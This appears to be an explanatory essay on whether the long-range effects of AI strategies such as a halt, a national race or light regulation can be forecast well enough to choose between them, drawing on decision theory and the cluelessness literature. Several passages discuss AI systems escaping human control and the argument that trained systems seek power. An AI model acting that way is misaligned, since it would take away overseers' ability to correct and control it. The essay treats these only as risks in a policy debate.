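# Whether the long-range consequences of AI strategies can be forecast well enough to choose between them

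## What it means to forecast the consequences of an AI strategy

An AI strategy, or path, is a course of action on advanced artificial intelligence that a company, a government or a movement could follow for years. Examples include a coordinated slowdown of development, a national race for the lead, and carrying on as before. Forecasting a strategy's consequences means saying what would happen if someone followed it, usually with a probability attached.

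Any strategy consists of many smaller acts. *Framing AI strategy* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) lists those open to states and AI laboratories. States can regulate, nationalise companies, pay for research, sign treaties, and disrupt or attack projects abroad. Laboratories can release a system or hold it back, publish their research or keep it secret, admit an outside auditor, merge, or agree with one another to avoid risky designs. The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* also covers hardware suppliers, standards bodies, civil society and the media. Funders and campaigners have little direct power over what anyone builds, but they also choose between strategies. For example, a foundation that pays for research on how to police a treaty has backed one strategy over others.

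### Rival strategies and the outcomes at stake

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four strategies. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, and think human extinction is the likely result if anyone builds far-superhuman AI soon. Under "Off Switch and Halt", countries build the means to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work, and eventually stop it worldwide until the field has good grounds to think it can resume safely. In a "US National Project", the American government races to develop advanced AI and to control its development everywhere. "Light-Touch" is close to the present arrangement of private development with little regulation. Under "Threat of Sabotage", AI advances slowly because countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects. Barnett and Scher rated each strategy on four large risks.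 One of these risks, "bad lock-in", is that the world gets stuck with harmful values or institutions, such as a stable global dictatorship.

| Strategy | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

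Each cell is a forecast, though it comes without a probability and reflects the judgement of Barnett and Scher, who favour the first row. On their ratings, a halt does at least as well as every rival in every column, so one can prefer it without weighing one risk against another. They also list drawbacks that the four columns leave out, namely that a halt is hard to bring about and delays AI's benefits. The National Project and Light-Touch are harder to rank. The project has a lower risk of misuse but higher risks of war and lock-in, so the ranking depends on how much each of those matters.

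Others have ranked similar options differently. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) finds flaws in lifting all restraints, in a voluntary halt and in a state monopoly, and recommends deterrence, nonproliferation and containment, as in the Cold War. Barnett and Scher treat the deterrence part of that plan as close to their Threat of Sabotage scenario, which they rate as having a high risk of war.

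Some of the outcomes people care about are already under way. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) discusses fraud, cyberattacks, help for makers of biological weapons, and signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some exposed occupations, along with benefits in healthcare and research. The most extreme outcome it covers is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Based on evidence published before December 2025, the report judged that the systems of the time lacked the necessary abilities. A later review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), finds such scenarios weakly plausible and still recommends continued monitoring. The probability of the worst outcome is therefore in dispute, but that outcome still weighs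 heavily in many comparisons because a permanent loss would leave no chance to correct the mistake.

### Four kinds of forecast

Suppose a doctor must choose between treatments A and B for a patient with kidney stones. *Causal Confirmation Measures* works through such a choice using real figures from 700 patients, 350 for each treatment.

| Success rate | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
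| Small stones | 93% of 87 patients | 87% of 270 patients |
| Large stones | 73% of 263 patients | 69% of 80 patients |
| All patients, as treated | 78% | 83% |
| All patients, with the same mix of stones | 83% | 78% |

An *absolute forecast* is a prediction of how things will turn out, whatever the doctor chooses. Treatment worked for about 80% of the 700 patients, so it is reasonable to forecast that this patient will probably do well.

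A *comparative forecast* is a prediction that one option will lead to better results than another, such as "A will do better for this patient than B." It can be correct even when the absolute forecast is poor. A doctor who has not yet measured the stone cannot say whether the chance of success with A is 93% or 73%, but A has the higher rate in both of the first two rows.

A *conditional forecast* is the probability of an outcome in cases where someone actually takes the option. The third row shows these forecasts, 78% for A and 83% for B. They are correct, and an insurance clerk who knows only which treatment a patient had should expect success at those rates.

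A *causal forecast* is the probability of an outcome if the doctor brought the option about, with everything else as it is. The last row gives these forecasts, and the order of the two treatments reverses there. Doctors had given A mostly to patients with large stones, which are harder to treat. *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* points out that success rates differ by 16 percentage points between small and large stones but by only 5 between the treatments, so the sorting of patients can outweigh the effect of the treatment. Applying each treatment's success rates to the same mix of patients undoes the sorting. About 51% of the 700 patients had small stones, which gives A 0.51 × 93 + 0.49 × 73, or about 83%, and B 0.51 × 87 + 0.49 × 69, or about 78%. This works only if stone size is the one difference between the groups that matters. Statisticians call such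 a reversal Simpson's paradox, and *Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research* (Bonovas and Piovani, 2023) traces it to an overlooked factor that is unevenly spread between the groups.

The conditional forecast is P(success | A), and the causal one is P(success | do(A)). Policy forecasters easily confuse the two. Dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), an essay by a pseudonymous blogger, gives an example from a prediction market, where people bet on events and the prices serve as probabilities. The prices implied an 18% chance that someone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat in 2022 if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and 5.4% if it did not. The zone itself might raise the risk, because NATO and Russian planes would clash. But a declaration would also reveal that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people had thought, and such leaders might also send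 in tanks. The prices are consistent with either explanation. A coordinated AI slowdown raises the same difficulty. Governments might agree to one only after a frightening accident, so worlds with a slowdown could be more dangerous than worlds without one, even if the slowdown itself reduces the danger.

A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives the example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 infections that turns out wrong because it leads governments to introduce social distancing.

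### How forecasters get their numbers, and how to score them

A common starting point is a *base rate*, which is how often something has happened in a chosen class of similar cases. The rate depends on the class. For the kidney patient, the base rate of success is 80% among all patients, 88% among those with small stones and 72% among those with large ones. The doctor can measure the stone to see which of the narrower classes applies, but someone who wants a base rate for the success of an AI treaty must first decide whether it belongs with arms control treaties, environmental agreements or bans on particular technologies.

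*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If a doctor tells each of a hundred patients that a treatment has an 80% chance of working, and it works for about eighty of them, the doctor is well calibrated at that level. If it works for only sixty, the doctor was overconfident.

The *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures the accuracy of each forecast. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the treatment works and 0.64 if it fails. A forecaster's overall score is the average across all forecasts, and lower is better. The doctor who tells every patient 80%, and is right on average, scores 0.16, whereas a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. A colleague who tells half the patients 95%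 and the other half 65%, and is right about both groups, is no better calibrated but scores about 0.14, because these forecasts distinguish the patients the treatment is more likely to help.

Causal forecasts are hard to score because only one of the outcomes they compare can be observed. We can see how a patient does under one treatment, but not how the same patient would have done under another. Medical researchers address this by randomly assigning treatments to many patients. They can't do the same with global AI strategies, because the world as a whole follows only one at a time.

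### The rule for choosing

The *expected value* of an option is the average of the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If a success counts for 100 and a failure for 0, treatment A has an expected value of 83 and B has 78. But if A is the harsher operation and the patient counts the extra hardship as a loss of 10, A's expected value falls to 73 and B becomes the better choice, although no probability has changed. Similarly, people who agree on every forecast about AI can disagree about strategy because they value the outcomes differently.

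The choice rule is to prefer A to B when the expected value of bringing about A exceeds that of bringing about B:

E[value | do(A)] > E[value | do(B)]

In *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021) consider decisions such as whether to send a customer an offer, where the rule is to act if the expected outcome is better with the action than without it. They point out that a less accurate estimate of the difference between those outcomes can lead to a better decision. Suppose the true difference is +2. An estimate of −1 is closer than an estimate of +12, but only the estimate of +12 leads to the right decision, which is to act. Their cases come from businesses with data on many customers. Nobody has comparable data for AI strategies, but the same arithmetic applies.

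Applying the rule first requires knowing the *direction* of an effect, meaning which option does better on the whole. This is harder than it may sound. If a strategy lowers the risk of misuse but raises the risk of war, the direction of its total effect depends on the size of each change.

*Size* also matters when acting takes money or other resources. Fernández-Loría and Provost describe a firm that will send an offer only if it raises the chance of a purchase by at least one percentage point. That firm needs to know whether the effect is that large, not just that the offer helps. Size also determines how much someone loses by choosing wrongly. Decision theorists call this loss regret, the value of the best option minus the value of the one chosen, and it is small when the two strategies are nearly equal.

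*Duration* is how long the effect lasts. If a slowdown makes the world better by 5 units a year for two years, and everything then returns to where it would have been, the total gain is 10 units. A new institution that adds 1 unit a year would add 50 if it lasted fifty years. A forecaster can be right about an effect's direction and its size in the first year, and still choose badly by misjudging how soon the effect fades.

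### Two senses of "long-range"

In the plainer sense, a forecast is long-range when it concerns events far in the future. The *Long-range forecasting* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, mentions a threshold of at least ten years and notes that no definition is generally accepted.

In the other sense, a forecast is long-range when it extends beyond a change large enough to make past patterns a doubtful guide. Base rates are then much less useful, and some of the possible outcomes may not have occurred to anyone. Astronomers can time an eclipse a century ahead because nothing that matters to the calculation will change before then. A forecast about office work three years from now may be far harder if the machines that do the work change completely in the meantime.

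AI could change the world greatly within a few years, but its rate of progress is uncertain. Bengio and colleagues present four kinds of scenario for 2030 that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, judged plausible. In these, progress stalls, slows, continues at its rapid pace, or accelerates until AI systems match or surpass people at cognitive tasks. The early part of a trend does not show which of these will follow. Passenger aircraft got much faster between 1930 and 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots, while DNA sequencing kept speeding up for two decades as new methods arrived. The largest uncertainty is whether AI will speed up AI research itself. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues cite, AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20% to a near future in which two years bring as much AI progress as the six from 2018 to 2024. Superforecasters,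 people with a strong record on general forecasting questions, gave it 8%. If each advance also hastens the next, Bengio and colleagues write, "decades of progress could happen in years". A strategy adopted today might then have to be judged by its effects on a world that is very different only three years from now.

Some people think nobody can foresee the distant consequences of AI strategies well enough to make arguing about those consequences worthwhile. Others reply that anyone who chooses a strategy, including carrying on as before, already assumes it will turn out better than the alternatives.

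## The argument that forecasting is pointless, and the reply that every choice assumes a forecast

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, makes the case against forecasting in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes. He argues that people can predict the short-term results of radical new technologies, imperfectly, but not the medium-term or long-term ones. Most living Americans, he says, have known only a sheltered period of history, in which their country was dominant abroad and technology did not change radically, and AI will end that period. He compares AI with the printing press, which made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible but also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. He says nobody who saw the first presses had any real idea what they would bring, and he thinks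 the same was true at the start of the fossil fuel era.

Cowen responds to forecasts of human extinction with "radical agnosticism", on which every specific scenario is unlikely, extinction included. He thinks long arguments make people's judgement worse. Destroying is easier than creating, he argues, so a story in which AI kills everyone is quick to tell, while a story in which society holds together needs many things to fit in ways that are hard to imagine. He thinks people who keep arguing therefore grow more pessimistic and talk themselves into "an illusion of predictability". Cowen bases this on the people he reads and gives no evidence that the bias is usually toward pessimism. People who find it hard to imagine their world ending could be too optimistic.

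Cowen still recommends a strategy, which is to "take the plunge". He argues that the sheltered period will end whatever anyone does, and that AI at least offers large benefits, including help against other threats to humanity. In his view, America leads in AI, and waiting could leave the world with a "more Chinese" version of the problem. He sees no hope of an international agreement when governments can't revive the World Trade Organization or stop the war in Ukraine. He does support research on alignment, the task of making AI systems act as people intend, and has funded some of it through his grant programme.

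### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, answered Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to reason that because nobody knows how something will go, it will be fine. Alexander also thought humanity would probably survive AI, putting the chance of extinction at 33%, but he objected that total uncertainty is no reason to think so. He couldn't tell what Cowen's best argument was, so he reconstructed three possibilities and tested them on an imaginary case in which astronomers see a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth.

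Perhaps Cowen meant that things very rarely kill off humanity, so without strong evidence one should stay close to that low base rate. But nobody has a base rate for alien starships, or for machines more intelligent than people, and the possible substitutes differ widely. Of about a hundred major inventions since farming began, none has killed everyone, which gives a rate of about 0%. Alexander contrasts this with about a dozen occasions when a more intelligent species of early human arose from an older one and, as he tells it, wiped the older one out, which gives a rate of about 100%. Both comparisons are weak, because ploughs and steam engines can't make plans, and no early human species designed its successor. Some of those species may also have simply evolved into the next. Anyone who relies on either rate has to argue that it is the right one, which is as hard as any other way of forecasting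 what AI will do.

Or perhaps Cowen meant that extinction is one possibility among a hundred, so its chance is about 1%. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders who want uranium for their reactor. But this method would let anyone lower the estimated risk from the starship by thinking up more harmless explanations for it. The explanations also differ in breadth, since "the aliens want to study us" covers far more cases than "the aliens' religion requires them to hand out gingerbread every 555 years".

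Alexander's last guess is that Cowen counts a danger as zero until someone proves it is real. He compares this with doctors early in the Covid-19 pandemic who said there was no evidence that the virus could spread between humans, when nobody had yet studied it.

Alexander's own rule is that a person with no information about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. This rule has the same fault he found in counting scenarios. Someone who knew nothing about AI could give 50% to extinction, 50% to a golden age and 50% to little change. These can't all be right, because at most one of the three will happen and the probabilities add up to 150%. The number depends on how people divide up the possibilities, so radical uncertainty can't show that AI is either dangerous or safe. Alexander's 33% must come from somewhere else, and in the post he says only that he has thought about the question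 a lot.

By autumn 2026 Alexander was arguing from a trend. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, he writes that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3 and that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, so at some point the series will pass human level. This forecast gives a direction, with some history to support it, but no date. It is an absolute forecast about AI's abilities, and someone could accept it while favouring either a slowdown or a race.

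### Trust in adaptation is also a forecast

Alexander's summary leaves out much of the support for Cowen's plunge. A stronger version of Cowen's case begins with his remark that Americans designed or tolerated a decentralised society so that they could take such plunges. He also appeals to his readers' "inner Hayekian", after Friedrich Hayek, the economist who argued that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among too many people for any planner to collect. On this view, officials who restrict AI must know in advance which uses are dangerous. A free society doesn't need that knowledge, because many people try the technology, and customers, competitors, courts and legislators correct the failures as they appear. Nobody in Gutenberg's time could have written a good long-term plan for printing, and Europe adapted to it without one.

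This argument has the advantage of needing much less foresight than a detailed prediction. Someone might know that one way of correcting mistakes works better than another without knowing which mistakes people will make, just as the doctor could prefer treatment A before measuring the kidney stone.

Cowen's position still depends on a comparative forecast, that AI will turn out better if many people correct errors as they go than if a central authority restricts it. This requires that people notice the errors in time, that someone is left to correct them, and that the corrections spread faster than the harm. Printing met these conditions, and Europe recovered from the Wars of Religion that followed the press. Cowen's opponents doubt that advanced AI would allow a similar recovery, and he can't answer them by saying that nobody knows what will happen.

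Cowen's examples are also a biased sample, because nobody would be here to list a technology that had killed everyone. When he says that anyone redoing history would accept the printing press "in a heartbeat", he compares having the press with not having it. A government deciding how fast to develop AI is instead choosing whether to have it sooner or later, and with more or fewer controls. Europe's history with the press can't show how a slower or more restricted introduction would have gone.

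Cowen has kept forecasting since. In the EconTalk podcast *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he said that people who fear extinction need a more convincing case and are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) reports on a keynote in which he expected AI to raise growth only from about 2% to about 2.5%, because of human bottlenecks, and not to cause mass unemployment. When a friend asked that summer what could stop or significantly slow AI, Cowen answered, "Not much." If he is right, a slowdown isn't an option and there is no point comparing it with other strategies. But his answer is itself a forecast about politics and technology over years, and in 2023 he thought nobody was good at predicting even the medium-term results of such changes.

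Cowen has also challenged people worried about AI to turn their fears into investment predictions. This is a Hayekian test, since market prices combine what many scattered people know. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replies that the worried people he knows mostly recommend optimistic investments, such as shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. They expect AI to transform the economy and think there is some chance that it then kills everyone, but only the first belief helps an investor decide what to buy. Interest rates may be better evidence for Cowen, because they ought to rise if many lenders expected either sudden wealth or extinction. Shapira, who campaigns against AI risk, concedes Cowen's point about interest rates in the podcast *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*. But share prices and interest rates test only an absolute forecast, because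 they reflect what investors expect to happen and can't show whether a slowdown would do better than carrying on.

### Extinction probabilities as a basis for policy

In 2024, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made a narrower argument against estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, argues that a forecaster could try to justify such an estimate to a sceptic using past cases, theory or personal judgement, but that none of these works for extinction from AI.

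Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the past accidents of similar drivers, and using a different dataset might change the estimate by 20%. Extinction by AI has no similar past cases. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as comparisons, but Narayanan and Kapoor think we can learn nothing from these about whether someone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

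A good theory can sometimes help forecasters estimate the risk of an event that has never happened. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid ruin a civilisation, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the skies long enough to destroy agriculture. This works because an impact is a purely physical event. The risk from AI depends on technical progress and on how people govern AI, and nobody has a comparable model of either.

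Forecasters then have to rely on judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, after months of trying to persuade each other. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't show whom to trust, because errors about rare events barely change a forecaster's score. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything, one of whom never states a figure below 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, it takes about a trillion forecasts before the better one is 95% likely to have the better Brier score. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out and roughly 80,000 forecasts would be enough, though that is still far more than one person could make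 with care.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who already worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting. They set aside possible reasons for underestimates because they think anyone who wants to restrict others' freedom bears the burden of proof. Their complaint is still being made. In autumn 2026, after Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* found that the press did little to question where such claims came from.

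A wide spread of estimates doesn't always affect the decision. Suppose a safety rule would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth, and its costs are as bad as adding 0.01 percentage points to that risk. The rule is worth having if the risk is above 0.1%, so the median expert and the median superforecaster should both support it. But this calculation also requires an estimate of how much the rule cuts the risk, which an overall probability of extinction doesn't provide.

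One reader's comment on the essay explains why it is hard to get from one to the other. With asteroids, we can estimate what would happen if nobody did anything, and then how much a defence would help. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable in order to sell them. A single probability of doom therefore combines the danger with people's responses to it.

Narayanan and Kapoor then make a comparative forecast of their own. They reject restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk), and leave the argument for a later essay. Aryeh Englander objected in a comment on AI Snake Oil, the newsletter's earlier name, that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that people can know whether a policy raises or lowers the risk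 without knowing how high the risk is, but people who think restrictions would lower it can give the same answer. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that suit a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. Englander asks that the policies also help if the risk is high.

### Predicting AI from first principles

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns against another kind of overconfidence. He writes that people who don't build AI systems every day badly misjudge how easily clean-sounding stories turn out wrong and how hard it is "to predict AI behavior from first principles". He is criticising the argument that training an AI system on many different tasks will inevitably teach it to seek power, because power helps with almost any task. Amodei thinks the argument's defenders mistake a vague point about incentives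 for a proof. They assume that a system pursues one narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers have found that models pick up many humanlike motives from their training text. Defenders reply that power is useful whatever motives today's systems have, so someone could always build a stronger system that does pursue it.

Amodei regards the unpredictability as a danger in itself, because some of the strange behaviours that training produces could be persistent and destructive, but he doesn't conclude that planning is useless. He recommended beginning with limited rules and adopting stronger ones if evidence of concrete danger appeared. This too is a comparative forecast, because it assumes that the evidence would arrive early enough to act on and that adopting strict rules immediately would do more harm than waiting. Shapira notes that by that autumn Amodei had published a call to slow AI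 down, with a caveat about China.

His warning applies most strongly to forecasts of how a particular system will behave. A forecast about strategies also depends on how governments and companies behave. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of AI companies, quotes the writer Casey Mock, who accuses people who warn of AI disaster of treating politicians as game pieces and ignoring bad faith, whims and petty rivalries. This is a good reason to doubt any strategy that needs many governments to act sensibly. Yet Marcus also claims that the warnings sped AI up by giving the companies free publicity and persuading the White House that the technology was vital. To know that, he would have to know how fast AI would have advanced without the warnings, which depends partly on what the same unpredictable politicians would have done.

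### When both paths share the same uncertainty

Suppose aligning advanced AI could be easy, medium or hard, and nobody knows which. Two paths have the following chances of a good outcome.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 84% | 54% | 24% |
| Path B | 80% | 50% | 20% |

The absolute forecast is very poor. Depending on how hard alignment is, the chance of a good outcome on path A could be anywhere from 24% to 84%. But A is 4 points better in every column, so its overall advantage is

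4 × P(easy) + 4 × P(medium) + 4 × P(hard) = 4

whatever the three probabilities are, since they add up to 1. Someone who is sure alignment is easy and someone who is sure it is hard should both choose A.

Real strategies may be harder to rank. Suppose A is now a slowdown. If alignment is hard, the extra time for research is valuable. If alignment is easy, the delay brings little benefit and leaves more time for something else to go wrong, such as a careless rival catching up.

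| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 76% | 50% | 32% |
| Path B | 80% | 50% | 20% |

A's advantage is now

12 × P(hard) − 4 × P(easy)

so B is better if "easy" is more than three times as likely as "hard", and A is better if it is less. With probabilities of 60% for easy, 25% for medium and 15% for hard, B wins by 63.5 to 62.9. At 50%, 30% and 20%, A wins by 59.4 to 59. If "medium" has a probability of 20%, the *break-even probability* of "hard", at which the two paths come out equally good, is also 20%.

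Even here, the comparison is less uncertain than the outcome. If all three cases are equally likely, path B's chance of success has a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of about 24 points. The difference between A and B has a standard deviation of only about 7. The reason is that

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation, and Cov is the covariance, which is large when the two paths do well and badly in the same circumstances. In the first table, the covariance cancels the rest completely.

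Only shared uncertainty cancels in this way. If someone estimates the two paths separately, and each estimate has an independent error of 10 points, the difference has an error of about 14 points, much larger than an advantage of 4. So anyone who claims such an advantage needs a reason to think it would persist across the different cases. For example, path A might be path B plus outside safety tests that catch a few dangerous systems however hard alignment is. A critic could answer that the tests would slow careful companies and help careless ones, in which case the second table may be closer to the truth.

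### Having to choose and having a reason to choose

A government that puts off choosing an AI strategy still follows one, because companies go on developing AI under the existing rules. Cowen similarly says there is no option of "ongoing stasis". People who defend a path by its results, including carrying on as before, are claiming that it will turn out better than the alternatives, so they can't also dismiss every comparative forecast as worthless. This reply works against Cowen's argument for the plunge and Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restrictions would probably increase the risk.

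The reply that every choice assumes a forecast is too strong. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone could hold that principle without any view on which policy would have better results. People can also choose by habit or by tossing a coin. But people who defend their choices by the consequences do assume a forecast.

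Having to choose also doesn't give anyone a reason to choose A. A walker who reaches an unmarked fork at nightfall must go left, go right or stay put, and may have no reason to prefer any of these. If she goes left, that doesn't show she knew anything about the left-hand path. Similarly, in the second table, if nobody can say whether "easy" is more than three times as likely as "hard", a government must still follow A or B, but it has no reason based on results to prefer either. Some philosophers think it should then suspend judgement about which is better. The reply establishes that we must choose, but a reason to choose A has to come from evidence about the odds of "easy" and "hard", or about the size of the gap in each column.

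The value of arguing about that evidence depends on how much it could improve the choice. In the second table, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, A gives a 59.4% chance of a good outcome. If research could reveal how hard alignment is before anyone chose, the government would take B in the easy case and A in the hard one, and the chance would rise to 61.4%, so settling the question could add at most two points. In the first table it would add nothing, because A is better in every case. Arguing about how hard alignment is would then be as pointless as Cowen thinks, at least for this choice, and people would do better to argue about whether A's 4-point advantage is real.

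## Theoretical limits on comparing distant effects

Almost anything a person does changes who is born later. A driver who stops for a pedestrian gets home a few seconds late, a different sperm fertilises an egg, and the resulting child and all its descendants would not otherwise have existed. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman argued that people therefore have no idea what most consequences of their actions will be, and can't decide what to do by adding them up. His example is a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman whose descendants include Hitler.

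### Effects that cancel and effects that don't

Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), accepted that these effects may be huge but denied that they always matter to a decision. In *simple cluelessness*, a person has no reason to expect the unforeseeable effects to favour either option. Stopping for the pedestrian might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might driving on, and nothing makes one more likely than the other. Suppose stopping does 1 unit of visible good, and its unforeseeable effects are equally likely to add 1,000 units or take 1,000 away. Its expected value is

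1 + (0.5 × 1,000) − (0.5 × 1,000) = 1

Stopping will turn out worse about half the time, but it is still the better choice on the evidence.

A person facing *complex cluelessness* has reasons to expect large distant effects, both good and bad, but no principled way to weigh those reasons. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, compares giving to the Against Malaria Foundation with giving to Make-a-Wish, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. The malaria charity clearly does more good in the short run. But saving many children's lives could change the size of later populations, and a larger population could bring faster progress or more conflict over resources. These effects don't depend on chance changes in who is conceived, and a gift to Make-a-Wish has no matching effects to cancel them.

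Slowing AI down raises the same difficulty, because it gives researchers time and careless rivals an opening, and neither effect has an equal counterpart if everyone carries on as before. Lewis considers estimates in such cases fragile, meaning that more thought or evidence would probably change them a lot, but he thinks people should still act on them.

In *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, the philosopher Alan Hájek (2024) doubts that there is even a fact about what an untaken option would have led to. He imagines someone who helps an old lady across the street instead of going to the pub. If the person had gone to the pub, they might have arrived a millisecond earlier or later, and either could have led to different children being born and a different history. Hájek finds it implausible that one of these histories is what would have happened. The earlier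 rule of comparing expected values doesn't need a single true history for the untaken option. But it does need probabilities for the possible histories, and complex cluelessness is a doubt about where those probabilities would come from.

### How long a difference lasts

Even a predictable effect may fade, or somebody may undo it. In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, Christian Tarsney (2023) studies this problem as an objection to longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions affect the very distant future. He compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would produce about 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to a year of life in good health. Research to prevent a pandemic that could end civilisation would probably achieve nothing, but if it worked it might make a difference for millions of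 years.

The difference lasts only until an *exogenous nullifying event*, the term that the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper also uses. This is a later event, independent of the original choice, that removes the difference the choice made. For example, a war might destroy the civilisation that the research had saved. In a simplified form, the expected value of the research is

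EV = p × ∫ v(t) e^(−rt) dt

where *p* is how much the $1 million raises the probability of survival, *v(t)* is the value of a surviving civilisation in year *t*, and *r* is the yearly rate of nullifying events. The term e^(−rt) is the probability that none has happened by year *t*. If *r* is 1% a year, a difference has about a 37% chance of lasting a century. If *r* is 0.01%, it has a 99% chance.

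Tarsney chose a very low value for *p*. He calculated that $1 million buys about two trillionths of humanity's working hours over the next thousand years. If all those hours together would raise the chance of survival by one percentage point, *p* is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He also assumed that a surviving civilisation would settle space at a tenth of the speed of light, so the number of stars it could reach would grow roughly with the cube of time. On these assumptions, the research beats the health programmes if *r* is below about 0.000135 a year, or one nullifying event every 7,400 years. Delaying the start of space settlement until 500 years from now barely changes this threshold.

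If nobody ever leaves Earth, the threshold is much lower. If a surviving civilisation is worth 10 billion QALYs a year, the formula becomes *p* × 10¹⁰ / *r*, and the research has the higher expected value only if nullifying events come less than once every 50 million years. But *p* is very uncertain too. Tarsney mentions an estimate by Benjamin Todd that implies a value of about 10⁻⁷ for $1 million. At that value, the research has the higher expected value even if nullifying events come once every ten years or so.

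Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism looks strong to someone who simply maximises expected value. But if *r* is probably above the threshold, the case may rest on a tiny chance that *r* is very low or that the future is astronomically valuable. He calls such reasoning Pascalian, after Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite reward is worth betting on.

For an AI strategy, *lock-in* means a value of *r* close to zero. Suppose a slowdown costs the world 1 unit a year for five years, and raises by one percentage point the chance of founding an institution that adds 10 units a year for as long as it lasts. The expected gain is

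0.01 × 10 / r

which exceeds the 5-unit cost if *r* is below 2%, so that the institution lasts more than 50 years on average. If it would last 10,000 years, the expected gain is 1,000 units. But if the slowdown instead made the institution one percentage point *less* likely, the expected loss would be 1,000 units. The longer the effect lasts, the more it matters to know its direction.

Tarsney's model doesn't establish that direction. He points out that *p*, as a difference between two probabilities, can be negative, but he assumes that anyone considering the research judges it to be positive. He also notes that a buried object that doesn't corrode may stay put for a million years, but nobody would call this an important effect. Justifying a strategy by its distant effects requires a difference that is lasting, important and beneficial.

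### The unawareness argument

Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes on the EA Forum, thinks nobody can currently justify a claim about the direction of distant effects. He first argued this in a sequence of essays in 2025, and *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) restates the argument as three premises and a conclusion. The argument concerns only *impartial* reasons, which count everyone's welfare equally, wherever and whenever they live.

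Under the *normative premise*, we are justified in preferring A to B for such reasons only if we expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the possible consequences of both, would find that A has the higher expected value. It isn't enough that A seems good or follows a sensible rule of thumb. We needn't do the calculation ourselves, but we need some reason to think it would favour A.

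The *conceptual premise* is that if we understand the consequences of our options too coarsely, those consequences give us no reason to prefer one option to another. DiGiovanni rejects two ways around this. One is to assign each option a precise expected value anyway. He objects that any number would be arbitrary, since nothing in the evidence favours it over many others. The other is to trust a best guess about which option is better. He thinks such an intuition is one more piece of evidence to weigh, and can't settle the question when nobody knows how to weigh the rest.

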